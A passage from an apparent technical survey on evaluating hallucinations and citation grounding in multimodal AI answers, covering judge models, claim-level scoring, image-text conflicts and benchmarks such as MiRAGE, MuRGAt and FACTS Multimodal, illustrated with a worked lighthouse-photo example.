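The rule is logical, but it did worse than judging the sentence as a whole. On a test of 17,901 sentences, it corrected 468 of the whole-sentence method's errors and introduced 644 new ones. One reason is that mistakes accumulate. If a judge is right about 90% of facts and its errors are independent, it gets every fact right in a three-fact sentence only 73% of the time. Separating the facts also removed context that helped the judge understand them. When Vethiappan and colleagues showed the judge all the facts together as parts of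 one sentence, accuracy was 75.7%, slightly higher than the 75.4% for whole sentences.

This need not conflict with the finding by Lee and colleagues that isolated questions work best, because they separated an object's name from a long description that had misled the model. Vethiappan and colleagues instead separated short facts from the words that explained them. A claim-level check can avoid both problems by making a new request for each claim and including only the sentence it came from.

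The full system collects 12 verdicts on each sentence by combining two models, three ways of presenting the sentence and two styles of prompt. A majority vote was 76.9% accurate. A small classifier reached 80.3% by learning which patterns of labels, scores and agreement were reliable, without using the image or the sentence. In the example of the two girls, the 12 verdicts split evenly among the three labels. The vote's tiebreak gave "contradiction", but the classifier gave the correct label, "entailment".

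The classifier raised the share of neutral sentences that the system recognised from 55.1% to 68.2%, but this was still the lowest share of the three labels. The judges rarely mistook support for contradiction, but they confused neutral with both. Some of these apparent errors may come from the test data, SNLI-VE, in which other researchers had found many wrong neutral labels. Either way, an image checker's count of extrinsic hallucinations deserves less trust than its count of supported claims.

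After choosing a label, the system outlines the evidence in the image. For a contradiction, it outlines what the image shows in place of what the sentence describes, such as a cyclist where the sentence mentions a skater. If the only evidence is that something is missing, it doesn't draw an outline. Because it chooses the label before locating the evidence, it avoids VBackChecker's difficulty with things missing from the image.

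### Why judges misread pictures

Small and partly hidden objects are a common cause of wrong verdicts. When Yang and colleagues examined 50 of OmniHallu's mistakes on image descriptions, most involved such objects or subtle differences in attributes. The gull on the railing may take up only a few pixels. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) describes a checker that enlarges the relevant part of the image before abstaining on a claim. This lets it confirm some true claims it would otherwise have left undecided, but only if the underlying model can recognise the enlarged object. A close view also can't prove that an object is absent, because it may be just outside the view.

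Counting the things in an image is harder than recognising them. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) combined the answers of 12 models to questions about photos and reached 97.4% accuracy on yes-or-no questions but 80.8% on questions about numbers. Gemma 4 will give a count even when the image is missing, which suggests that some numbers come from what is typical of a scene and not from the photo. Asking a judge to list or mark each person before giving a total makes a wrong count easier to spot. Detectors mark each person automatically, but they undercount when someone is small or half hidden.

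A judge that misreads text in an image can get several verdicts wrong. If it reads "Kell Point" on the plaque as "Keel Point", it will reject the claim about the building's name and may then fail to connect the building to the passage that gives its height. Reading ability varies widely between models, with Bugaud's 17 individual models scoring between 46.4% and 82.9% on questions about text in images. A judge that is good at describing scenes may therefore be a poor choice for receipts, signs and scanned forms, and a dedicated text reader is worth the extra call.

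Judges also accept plausible but false details. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o score accurate, human-written descriptions and altered versions of them, giving it both the image and a second human description. Changing attributes, such as turning a wooden floor into a metal one, lowered the average share of claims it judged true by only 1.9 points, from 62.8% to 60.9%. GPT-4o also rejected, on average, more than a third of the claims in the accurate descriptions.

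Voting helps when models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. According to Bugaud, the 17 models were statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters on one large test. On 2.5% of its questions, the majority was always wrong, although the best model was usually right. Models from the same family shared the most errors. Having each family agree on one answer before the final vote raised accuracy on those questions by 26 points. A panel should therefore include models from different families, as OmniHallu's does.

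Models from different families still make related errors. Their errors correlated at 0.53, compared with 0.67 for models within the same family, where 1 would mean that two models always failed together. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes images on which three separately trained models confidently gave the same wrong answer while ignoring the relevant part of the picture. Adding votes can't correct an error that every model makes, so a unanimous panel still needs occasional human spot checks, especially on small objects, numbers and text.

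A judge can also be weaker than the model it checks. Lee and colleagues used LLaVA-NeXT (13B) to find errors in descriptions by the stronger GPT-4V, then used a language model to correct them. The share of true claims rose from 77.1% to 85.3%, but coverage fell from 53.5% to 48.4% because the weaker model had rejected many details that GPT-4V had described correctly. With a better judge, InternVL-Chat-V1.5, the share of true claims rose less, to 82.1%, but coverage stayed at 53.5%.

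## Checking against images and text together

Some claims in the lighthouse reply depend on the passage, so even a perfect image judge could not check every claim. The image alone leaves most of the ten claims unsupported, and so does the passage alone.

| Evidence | Supported | Contradicted | Unsupported | Support precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 1 (claim 3) | 1 (claim 5) | 8 | 10% |
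| Photo only | 3 (claims 1, 2 and 4) | 1 (claim 6) | 6 | 30% |
| Both, with the verdicts pooled | 4 | 2 | 4 | 40% |

The pooled row is correct only because the passage check used a reworded claim 3, "Kell Point is 31 metres tall". The original claim is about the building in the photo, and neither source alone supports it. With the original wording, pooling gives 3 supported, 2 contradicted and 5 unsupported claims. A claim left as "it is 31 metres tall" has the same problem.

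The reworded claim would pass even if the model had misread the plaque, so the checker needs a way to check the original claim against the image and the text together.

### Rules for combining verdicts

A claim is supported if it follows from the photo and the text taken together. Checking it against each source separately only tests whether it follows from the photo alone or the text alone. Claim 3 would fail both checks because the building's name comes from the photo and its height from the text.

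Separate checks miss contradictions for the same reason. If the reply had given the height as 40 metres, neither the photo nor the passage alone could refute it, but the two together would.

| What the separate checks find | Combined verdict | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source supports the claim, and none contradicts it | Supported | The supporting source is about something else |
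| At least one source contradicts it, and none supports it | Contradicted | The judge mistook silence for denial |
| One source supports it, and another contradicts it | Conflicting evidence, unless one source has priority | The sources describe different times |
| No source settles it | Check again with all the sources together | The judge invents the link between them |

The support rule fails if the passage describes a different lighthouse that is also called Kell Point. The contradiction rule fails if a judge with only the photo rejects "Kell Point was automated in 1984" because the photo shows no machinery. Two sources can also appear to conflict when both are correct. If the photo shows a white tower and a passage from 1990 describes a red one, someone may have repainted the tower.

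The support rule also gets more lenient as the number of sources grows, so a long list of retrieved documents can make a bad answer look well supported. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts an unsupported claim in 10% of checks, with independent errors. With *k* sources, the chance that at least one check accepts the claim is 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is 19% for two sources and 41% for five.

Checkers most often leave out the last rule. When Martin and colleagues scored articles against videos, their checker compared each claim with one video at a time and kept the best result, because several long videos would not fit into one request. They acknowledge that this method can't assess a claim that combines information from several sources.

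Joint evidence is also harder to find. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) introduces a test in which the evidence for an answer is a stretch of text, an image, or both. In the joint cases, the image must supply one thing named in the answer and the text another. Systems did much worse on these cases than on those with a single source. The paper's method finds evidence by measuring which parts of a document a model attends to while reading it. This takes about 2 seconds per question, compared with 16 when the same model is asked to name its evidence. A checker could use such a method to choose which image and passage to test together, though attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage supports the claim.

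In the lighthouse reply, only claims 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10 need the joint check. For each one, the judge should write down the link it relies on between the image and the text, for example "the plaque reads Kell Point, and the passage gives Kell Point's height as 31 metres", so that a reviewer can check the two separately.

### Checking the cited source

Pooling the sources shows whether any of them supports a claim, but a reader who follows a citation needs the cited source to support it. MiRAGE, the framework from Martin and colleagues, scores support from the cited source separately from support precision and coverage.

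Its checker splits each sentence into claims, and every claim inherits all the citations of its sentence. Let *c*₁ to *c*ₙ be the answer's claims, *D*ᵢ the sources that claim *c*ᵢ inherits, and *s* a support score between 0 and 1. Then:

citation precision = (1/*n*) × [*s*(*c*₁, *D*₁) + … + *s*(*c*ₙ, *D*ₙ)]

Citation recall starts from a list of *m* facts that the answer should contain. For each fact, the checker looks up which sources contain it, then finds the answer's sentences that cite any of those sources. The fact's credit, *b*ᵢ, is the score of the sentence that best supports it:

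citation recall = (1/*m*) × [*b*₁ + … + *b*ₘ]

Suppose the lighthouse reply cites the photo and the passage after its opening sentence, and only the passage after every other sentence. The cited sources support claims 1 to 3. The gull is in the photo, but its sentence cites only the passage, so claim 4 doesn't count towards citation precision. Citation precision is 3 out of 10, while support precision stays at 4 out of 10. If a checker compared claim 3 with the photo and the passage separately, citation precision would fall to 2 out of 10.

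For citation recall, the needed facts are the building's name, its height and the year 1984. The reply gives the first two with a valid source but gets the year wrong, so it scores 2 out of 3. If the opening sentence cited only the passage, the name would not count either, because only the photo identifies the building.

Older measures for text score whole sentences. ALCE (2023) compares a sentence with all its cited sources together, and ARGUE (2024) compares it with each source in turn. ARGUE would fail the reply's opening sentence twice, since the photo doesn't show the height and the passage doesn't show which building is pictured. Both measures would give no credit for a correct height in a sentence that also gave the wrong date. Splitting that sentence in two would raise the score without changing the content, so scoring whole sentences favors choppy writing.

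Martin and colleagues compared these measures with people's judgments using Kendall's tau, scaled from −100 to 100. Ragas has no citation score, so they used its context relevance score instead, which measures how much of the retrieved material bears on the question.

| Measure | Text reports: people's checks of citations | Video articles: people's checks of claims | Video articles: people's quality ratings |
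|---|---|---|---|
| MiRAGE citation precision | 79.2 | 26.7 | −10.4 |
| ARGUE sentence support | 66.3 | −3.3 | −5.0 |
| ALCE citation quality | – | −8.5 | −0.6 |
| Ragas context relevance | – | 3.0 | 23.0 |

The text result is good evidence for checking answers claim by claim. The claim-level measure agreed with human judgements more closely than ARGUE did, even though people had judged whole sentences, which should have favoured ARGUE.

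The video result is weaker because it comes from the small test with three versions of one system, where people looked for support in any relevant video, not just the cited one. Software had also added some of the citations after the articles were written. Claim-level scores tracked grounding somewhat better than the alternatives, but the results don't directly validate the citation score.

The judge also limits how reliable the check can be. Martin and colleagues tested how well several models judge whether a source supports a claim. Half of the video claims had support, so guessing would score about 50%.

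| Judge | Video | Audio and video | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 79.6% | – | – | 73.3% |
| CLUE (3B) | 74.6% | 70.1% | 89.8% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 50.5% | 45.2% | 81.9% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 22.1% | – | – | 64.0% |

If poor vision were the only problem, a judge would score near 50%, so Qwen2.5-VL's 22.1% suggests that it reversed many verdicts or gave unusable ones. The models saw one frame every two seconds at about 256 by 256 pixels, which would make a small plaque hard to read. CLUE was less accurate on claims that rest on both sound and picture than on claims that rest on either alone. Because accuracy varies this much between kinds of evidence, each pooled verdict should be recorded with its source.

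### Citing a moment in a recording

Even a correct citation to an hour-long video is hard to use. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MuRGAt, a test in which each citation must name a kind of evidence and a time range, such as "audio, 0:42–0:46".

The check first keeps the sentences that describe something a person could see or hear, and drops those that only state inferences from it. It then splits the remaining sentences into facts, and each fact keeps its sentence's citations. Finally, it determines whether the cited segments together fully support each fact and, if so, which of them are needed.

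One example sentence describes a physics video in which repulsive forces count as positive, and cites a stretch of audio and a moment of video. The first of its two facts needs both segments, and the second needs only the audio. Both facts have full support, so recall is 100%. The unnecessary video citation lowers the second fact's precision to 50%, so the sentence's average precision is 75%.

The terms conflict with those of MiRAGE, and anyone comparing results should check the definitions.

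| What the number measures | Name in MiRAGE | Name in MuRGAt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that their cited sources support | Citation precision | Recall |
| Share of citations that a claim needs | – | Precision |
| Share of needed facts stated with a valid source | Citation recall | – |
| Share of checkable sentences with any citation | – | Coverage |

The final MuRGAt score is the citation rate multiplied by the F1 of precision and recall. Without the citation rate, a model could score well by adding citations only to its safest sentence.

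People scored 80 answers by four models. On questions about everyday videos (the WorldSense dataset), the cited segments fully supported between 35.4% and 65.8% of the facts, depending on the model. On lecture videos with graphs and figures (Video-MMMU), the range was 14.9% to 32.5%.

Wan and colleagues then scored 100 more questions from each dataset automatically. On the lecture videos, two Gemini models answered equally well but had very different scores.

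| | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Checkable sentences with a citation | 88.2% | 63.4% |
| F1 of the citations given | 64.5 | 67.3 |
| MuRGAt score | 56.9 | 41.8 |

The table suggests that this gap comes mainly from missing citations. Gemini 3 Pro's citations were slightly better than Flash's, but it left more than a third of its checkable sentences uncited. This is a simpler explanation than the paper's, which is that stronger models answer from memory and invent citations to match. A developer who relied on the combined score might try to fix invented citations when the main problem is missing ones.

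Adding citations after the answer is written raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 51.7 to 65.2 on everyday videos but lowered it from 41.8 to 36.9 on lectures. Wan and colleagues found that the added citations often tied a step of reasoning to an arbitrary moment in the video. Having the model break the task into small operations, some of which search the video, raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by an average of 9.6 points on everyday videos, but lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points.

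The automatic score correlated at 0.86 with human scores. Much of that agreement probably comes from the citation rate, which is easier to score and had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was only 0.59 for whether the cited segments fully support the facts.

The annotations also show that claims can safely inherit all of a sentence's citations when those citations are grouped at the end. Only 14.8% of 600 sentences had more than one citation. In about 80% of those, the citations were grouped at the end, and annotators applied all of them to every fact in the sentence. When citations appear inside a sentence, the splitter should attach each one only to the fact beside it.

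### When the image and the text disagree

A judge that sees both the image and the text may resolve a conflict between them without reporting it. If a plaque in the image gave the height as 29 metres and the passage gave 31, the judge could accept "31 metres" and not mention the plaque.

In *CLASH*, Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko (2025) tested whether models notice when a photo and its caption conflict. They took captioned photos and had a language model change one object or attribute in each caption, such as a snowboarder to a skier. Each question was about the changed detail and didn't hint at the conflict. The four options were the answer from the photo, the answer from the caption, a wrong answer found in neither, and "conflicting information", which was correct. People verified all 1,289 test items.

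| Model | Reported the conflict | Followed the photo | Followed the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| InternVL 1.5 | 16.7% | 25.5% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.6% | 69.6% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-VL (30B) | 3.8% | 81.5% | 12.8% |

The two strongest models followed the caption more often than the photo when they missed a conflict, while GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3-VL mostly followed the photo. Using a different judge could therefore change which source the verdict follows, even with the same evidence and instructions.

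The answer format also affected how many conflicts the models reported. When they answered in their own words, GPT-4.1 Mini reported 39.9% of the conflicts, almost three times its multiple-choice rate, while GPT-5's rate fell to 81.2%, largely because it returned more empty answers. Training on about 15,000 examples raised the rate for LLaVA-1.5, an old model, from 0% to 76.9%, while its accuracy on matching photos and captions fell by less than two points. All of these models have newer successors, and the conflicts were simple, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current judge would handle a contract and a scanned invoice.

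Text can also change what a model reports seeing. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, paired 499 AI-generated pictures of strange scenes and 499 ordinary photos with a question and a sentence of text. For the strange pictures, the false sentence described what one would normally expect. These are GPT-5.1's results on strange pictures with false text, and with no text for comparison:

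| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture alone, no text | 26.3% |
| Picture and false text in one request | 7.9% |
| A description of the picture, written without the text and graded as the answer | 49.7% |
| Description first, then an answer, with the text visible in both steps | 63.7% |
| Description first, then an answer, with the text hidden from the first step | 84.2% |

With a single request, GPT-5.1 adopted the false claim in 92.0% of cases, although it was instructed to prioritize the picture. In the two-step procedures, the second step received the description and the text but not the picture.

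About three-quarters of the jump from 7.9% to 84.2% appeared while the text was still visible in both steps, so hiding the text explains only part of the gain. Hiding it added 20.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 3.5 to 8.2 points for four other models, but lowered Kimi-K2.5's accuracy by 5.2 points. Qwen3-Instruct did best with everything in one request, at 77.8%.

Adding true text did not always improve accuracy. A correct description of the strange scene lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Thinking by 8.4 to 13.6 points, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 20.7. Accuracy also depended on the source of the text. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the original false sentences, but when GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% in a single request. The 7.9% is therefore the result of one severe test and not a rate to expect in ordinary use.

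Both studies had models answer questions, not check claims, so applying their results to a judge is an inference. A judge that reads the passage first may report details from it as if they were in the photo. The claim could have the same effect, because it is also text about the photo. A cautious procedure is to ask a neutral question about the photo first ("How many people are on the gallery?"), record the answer, and only then show the judge the claim and the passage. The second step should include the photo again, which Lai and Huang's second step did not, so that the judge can correct a bad first reading.

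Hiding the text made some models worse, so this procedure should be tested first with the same judge that will check the answers. A few dozen claims with planted conflicts between the photo and the passage, where the photo is right in some cases and the passage in others, would show whether the judge reports conflicts and which source it favours.

### Tracing an error to its cause

A verdict of "contradicted" doesn't show where an error came from. The model may have copied it, misread a source or made it up.

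*RAGCHECKER* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) separates some of these causes for systems that write from retrieved passages. It compares each claim with a reference answer to see whether the claim is correct, and with the passages to see whether the system could have found it there. It counts a passage as relevant if it contains at least one fact from the reference answer.

| | In a relevant passage | Only in an irrelevant passage | In no passage |
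|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong claim** | Copied from useful material | Copied from useless material | The model's own error |
| **Correct claim** | Found in the passages | Found in the passages | The model's own knowledge |

The test covered eight systems and 4,162 questions. With GPT-4 and an older keyword search, 39.0% of the claims were wrong: 26.2% of all claims were errors copied from relevant passages, 4.1% were errors copied from irrelevant ones, and 8.7% were the model's own errors. A better search method cut the model's own errors to 5.7%, but errors copied from relevant passages rose to 28.9%, so the total barely changed. Checking only whether claims were supported would have shown a five-point improvement, from 87.9% to 92.9%, although the share of correct claims rose by only one point.

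The figures for copied errors are probably too high, because Ru and colleagues count any claim missing from the reference answer as wrong. A true extra detail from a relevant passage would be counted as a copied error. Someone should read a sample of these claims before blaming the passages.

The method covers only text, so without changes it would misattribute claims in the lighthouse reply. No passage mentions the gull, so the checker would credit that correct claim to the model's own knowledge. It would also list the third person on the gallery as the model's own error, without showing that the model had misread a photo. A multimodal version needs to include the image as another possible source.

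#### Evidence that the model never received

Some claims cite evidence the model had no access to. Wan and colleagues found that models that process video but not sound still cited the audio in up to 31.6% of their references. Such a citation is invalid even if the claim is true.

Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied a medical version of the problem. He took the complete records of 307 patients and hid up to four sources of evidence: an MRI scan, a PET scan, spinal fluid results and a genetic test. One model predicted whether a patient would develop dementia. Language models then wrote reports from a table showing how much each source contributed to the prediction. Kamalov calls a claim "phantom evidence" if it treats a hidden test as though the patient had taken it.

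When the prompt did not state that a test was missing, three small open models mentioned its absence in 47.9% of cases, and 2.1% of their claims about a named source were phantom evidence. Listing the missing tests in the prompt raised the first figure to 88.1% and lowered the second to 0.09%.

The automatic checker caught only 41% of the reports in which Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as a second judge, found phantom evidence. In a separate sample, another judge found phantom evidence in 17.5% of the reports written without a list of missing tests and in at most 0.6% of the others. Listing the missing tests helps, but the low rate per claim understates the original problem.

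The prediction system caused part of the problem. It filled in each missing value with a substitute, such as an average, and 12% to 23% of the weight in its explanations went to these substitutes. The language model then received a table that appeared to contain a result for a test the patient never had. Kamalov reports that the odds of phantom evidence doubled "for each unit" of this misplaced weight, where one unit is the change from none of the weight to all of it. At a more typical 20%, the odds would rise by only about 15%.

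The reverse error also occurs. When every test was available, 3.0% of the open models' reports described one as unavailable, compared with 0.19% when something was missing. The models never made this error when they filled in a form with a field for missing tests, where they could enter "none".

A simple safeguard is to save with each answer a list of the images and passages the model received, and whether the sound was included. The checker can then flag citations to anything not on the list before it judges whether the claims are true. It can also use the list to catch a statement that a photo is missing when the model had it.

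#### One misread object, many wrong facts

Suppose a user sends only the photo and asks for the building's history. The model misreads the plaque as "Bell Point", the name of another lighthouse, and correctly gives that lighthouse's height, builder, opening year, automation date and range. If the splitter writes every claim about "the building in the photo", the checker finds six errors, five of which look like gaps in historical knowledge. If the splitter writes those five claims about "Bell Point" instead, the checker finds only one error, the misread name.

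Neither count is a good description. The user received six false statements about the building, but the model made one mistake. The checker can tell the two apart by testing each fact against both buildings:

| | True of Bell Point | False of Bell Point |
|---|---|---|
| **True of Kell Point** | No error, by coincidence | Correct despite the wrong name |
| **False of Kell Point** | Follows from the misreading | A separate error |

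All five facts fall in the bottom left cell, so the model needs to get better at reading signs. Training it on the history of lighthouses would not improve this reply. The checker should keep all six errors and mark the other five as consequences of the first.

A second way to separate image recognition from knowledge is to repeat the question with the subject named. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* with GAMUT, a set of 1,813 questions about photos, most of them taken with smart glasses. They rewrote "what is this?" questions to name the subject, removed the image, and graded the answers with nearly the same checklists. The comparison covers 1,806 questions, scored on a scale from −100 to 100.

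| Model | With the subject named | With the photo | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7 | 58.7 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.2 | 51.8 | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.9 | 53.1 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 56.5 | 34.2 | 22.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.8 | 41.5 | 12.2 |

All 14 models improved when given the subject's name. The gain estimates how many points a model loses by having to identify the subject. The rest of the gap to 100 comes from facts the model omits or gets wrong even when it has the name. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that gap is 26.3 points, so better vision alone would not bring it close to a full score.

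Scores rise by 6.8 to 22.3 points when models are given text instead of the photo, a range too wide for Chen and colleagues' description of the effect of identification as roughly constant across models. GPT-4o scores 7.3 points below Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the photo but 2.7 points above it without, so using the photo scores to rank the two by knowledge would put them in the wrong order. The gain also doesn't measure vision alone, because the text version drops the checklist item for naming the subject.

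The same comparison can help to explain a single wrong claim, provided that the person running the check can question the model again. For the wrong automation date, the tests would go in this order:

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the claim with the original answer. | The answer gives 1984. | The splitter changed the date. |
| Look at the list of what the model received. | The passage isn't on it. | The passage never reached the model. |
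| Search the supplied sources for "1974". | A source gives that year for Kell Point. | The model copied an error. |
| Look up 1974 in records of similar lighthouses. | It is Bell Point's date. | The model may have confused the two. |
| Ask again several times, naming Kell Point and leaving out the photo. | The date is now right. | The model misread the photo. |
| The same test | The date is still wrong. | The model misread the passage or relied on a false memory. |

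Repeating the question matters because a model can give different dates on different runs. If 1974 appears in two of ten answers with the photo and in one of ten without it, the photo probably isn't the cause.

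## Turning verdicts into a score

The same verdicts on the ten claims in the lighthouse reply can give a score of 0.40, 0.50 or 0.70, depending on which claims the score leaves out and which test of correctness it uses. Anyone who publishes such a score has to state both choices.

### The basic numbers

Suppose an answer has *n* claims, and the evidence supports *s* of them, contradicts *c* and leaves *u* open. Suppose also that a good answer needs *m* facts, and this one states *f* of them correctly. Then:

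- support precision = *s* / *n*
- intrinsic rate = *c* / *n*
- extrinsic rate = *u* / *n*
- coverage = *f* / *m*
- harmonic mean of support precision *p* and coverage *r* = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

Support precision and the two hallucination rates add up to 1, unless some claims have conflicting evidence and are counted in a separate rate. The table shows how these numbers change when the checker leaves out some of the claims about Kell Point.

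| Claims counted | Supported | Contradicted | Unsupported | Support precision | Intrinsic rate | Extrinsic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| All except unsupported filler (9 and 10) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only relevant claims (1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

If the score leaves out only the unsupported filler, a model can only gain by adding remarks that don't help the user. In an answer about a photo of a lighthouse, mentioning the gull still earns credit, while giving the age of the Pharos carries no penalty. Leaving out the remark about the Pharos may seem fair, since nobody expects the photo to show its age.

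Leaving out every off-topic claim removes that advantage. Support precision happens to stay at 0.50, now from three claims out of six instead of four out of eight. The intrinsic rate falls to 0.17 because the miscount of people on the gallery is excluded, so the results should also list every contradiction.

The score is much higher when the claims are checked against outside facts. Seven of the ten are true, including those about the harbour authority's role, the purpose of lighthouses and the age of the Pharos, so the reply scores 0.70.

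Coverage is measured against the separate list of what the user asked for. The reply gets two of the three items on that list right, so its coverage is 0.67. The harmonic mean of that coverage and the support precision of 0.40 is 0.50.

| Number | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Support precision, all claims (0.40) | How much of the reply can a reader confirm from the photo and the passage? |
| Intrinsic rate, all claims (0.20) | How much of the reply conflicts with them? |
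| Extrinsic rate, all claims (0.40) | How much of the reply would a reader have to look up elsewhere? |
| Support precision without unsupported filler (0.50) | How much can a reader confirm if irrelevant background carries no penalty? |
| Support precision, relevant claims (0.50) | How well grounded is the part that deals with the question? |
| Share true in outside records (0.70) | How much of the reply is true, whatever the evidence? |
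| Coverage (0.67) | How much of what the user asked for did the reply get right? |
| Harmonic mean (0.50) | How does the reply do on grounding and coverage together? |

The harmonic mean of two numbers is closer to the lower one than their ordinary average is. If every claim in an answer had support but none gave a fact the user needed, the ordinary average would be 0.50 and the harmonic mean would be 0.

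The harmonic mean can still hide large differences. The reply "This is Kell Point lighthouse" has a support precision of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.33, so its harmonic mean is 0.50, the same as the longer reply's. Everything in the short reply is supported, but it leaves two parts of the question unanswered. The longer reply answers two parts correctly, gets the third wrong, and lacks support for six of its ten claims. Martin and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall alongside their harmonic mean for all MiRAGE results.

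### Checking against the sources or a written reference

MiRAGE's information score, InfoF1, is a harmonic mean of this kind. Let *c*₁ to *c*ₙ be the claims in answer *A*, *r*₁ to *r*ₘ the facts in a reference, and *R* the material that the claims are checked against. A support score, sup, runs from 0 to 1. Then:

information precision = (1/*n*) × [sup(*c*₁, *R*) + … + sup(*c*ₙ, *R*)]

information recall = (1/*m*) × [sup(*r*₁, *A*) + … + sup(*r*ₘ, *A*)]

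The score has two forms. In the "collection" form, *R* is the sources themselves, such as the relevant videos. In the "reference" form, *R* is a text that stands in for them, such as a human-written article or a list of facts. The reference form requires less work because the judge only compares one text with another.

The reference form penalises true claims that the reference leaves out. Suppose the written reference for the lighthouse is "The photo shows Kell Point lighthouse, which is 31 metres tall and was automated in 1984." The gull is in the photo, but the reference doesn't mention it, so information precision falls from 0.40 to 0.30 and the harmonic mean from 0.50 to 0.41. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that no human-written reference is exhaustive. The reference form can also credit claims that the sources don't support. If the reference's writer had looked up the harbour authority's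 role and included it, claim 7 would count as supported although neither the photo nor the passage mentions it.

The two forms measure such different things that their rankings of systems barely agree. Martin and colleagues compared both forms with human judgments of articles written from videos. The numbers are Kendall's tau values from their small test of one system.

| Automatic score | People's checks against the videos | People's comparison with a written reference | People's quality ratings |
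|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, checked against the videos | 73.3 | −3.3 | 20.8 |
| Precision, checked against the reference | −6.7 | 77.2 | 39.1 |
| Recall, checked against the reference | −13.3 | 76.2 | 66.6 |

Each form of precision agreed well only with people who did the same kind of check. A high score against a reference is therefore poor evidence that an answer is grounded in its sources. Recall agreed best with quality ratings, perhaps because readers notice missing content more easily than missing support. That result may not generalise, because the average agreement between recall and quality ratings was −19.9 on a second set of video articles.

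Martin and colleagues suggest the reference form for quick checks and the collection form for a full evaluation, but in their experiments they always measured recall against a reference, because extracting every fact from a set of long videos would be impractical. The lighthouse scores use the same mixture, with precision based on the photo and passage, and coverage based on a short list of needed facts. This is the best choice for most checks, since a checker can tell from the sources whether a claim has support, but not which facts the user needs.

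### Passing or failing the whole answer

FACTS Multimodal, the December 2025 test from Cheng and colleagues, treats some facts as more important than others. For each of about 1,500 questions about images, people wrote a grading rubric that lists essential facts, which a satisfactory answer must contain, and non-essential facts, which add context.

A judge model then gives two verdicts. The coverage verdict depends only on the essential facts. The no-contradiction verdict requires that nothing in the answer contradicts the image, common knowledge or either kind of fact. An answer passes only if both are favourable.

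Under this rule, a non-essential fact can make an answer fail but can't help it pass. The description of the alphabet mural covers every essential fact and fails only because it makes a mistake about the artist's signature, which is non-essential. It would have passed if it had left the signature out. A cautious model would learn to leave out such details.

The lighthouse reply would fail because of the wrong date. It would still fail if the date were corrected, because its count of people contradicts the image. The invented cost of 40,000 pounds probably wouldn't make it fail, since that figure conflicts with neither the photo nor common knowledge, and a rubric for this question would be unlikely to mention it.

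The verdict also depends on how the rubric's writer understood the question. In another example from the paper, a user asks what a locomotive is and what year "it" was introduced. The rubric gives 1949 for that particular locomotive. The answer gives 1939 for the model line and 1945 for when the locomotive was built, and the judge marks a contradiction. A model line can be ten years older than one locomotive's entry into service, so the answer and the rubric may both be right.

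"Covers the essential facts" may also be less strict than it sounds. When Cheng and colleagues tested the coverage judge, they used a threshold of 0.5 to ensure that an answer contained most of the essential facts. The lighthouse reply, which contains two of the three, would meet that threshold.

Readers can work out why each model's answers failed from the published rates for coverage, no contradiction and passing. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its answers and passed on 46.9%, so 20.8% of its answers had enough coverage but failed because they contained a contradiction.

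| Model | Coverage | No contradiction | Passed | Failed only for a contradiction | Failed only for coverage | Failed for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.8% | 46.9% | 20.8% | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4% | 57.3% | 46.1% | 22.3% | 11.2% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% | 15.8% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 51.1% | 39.2% | 22.9% | 11.9% | 26.0% |
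| Grok 4 | 57.8% | 32.0% | 25.7% | 32.1% | 6.3% | 35.9% |

The top three models' pass rates are too close to rank, because each has a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points. Among answers that failed for only one reason, GPT-5's more often left out essential facts, while the two Gemini models' more often contained a contradiction. Grok 4 covered almost as much as GPT-5 but contradicted something in 68% of its answers, so its pass rate was 18 points lower. The judge's mistakes, which the next section covers, add uncertainty to all these figures.

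On 25 March 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro still had the highest score on the multimodal leaderboard, 46.86%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then had the best average across the four FACTS tests, so its overall lead came from the tests without images.

### Weighing omissions against errors

Unlike a pass-or-fail rule, GAMUT, the 2026 benchmark from Chen and colleagues, gives credit for partly correct answers and scores a missing essential fact differently from a wrong one. Its questions need answers of several paragraphs. One asks what dish is in the picture, what goes into it and how to prepare it.

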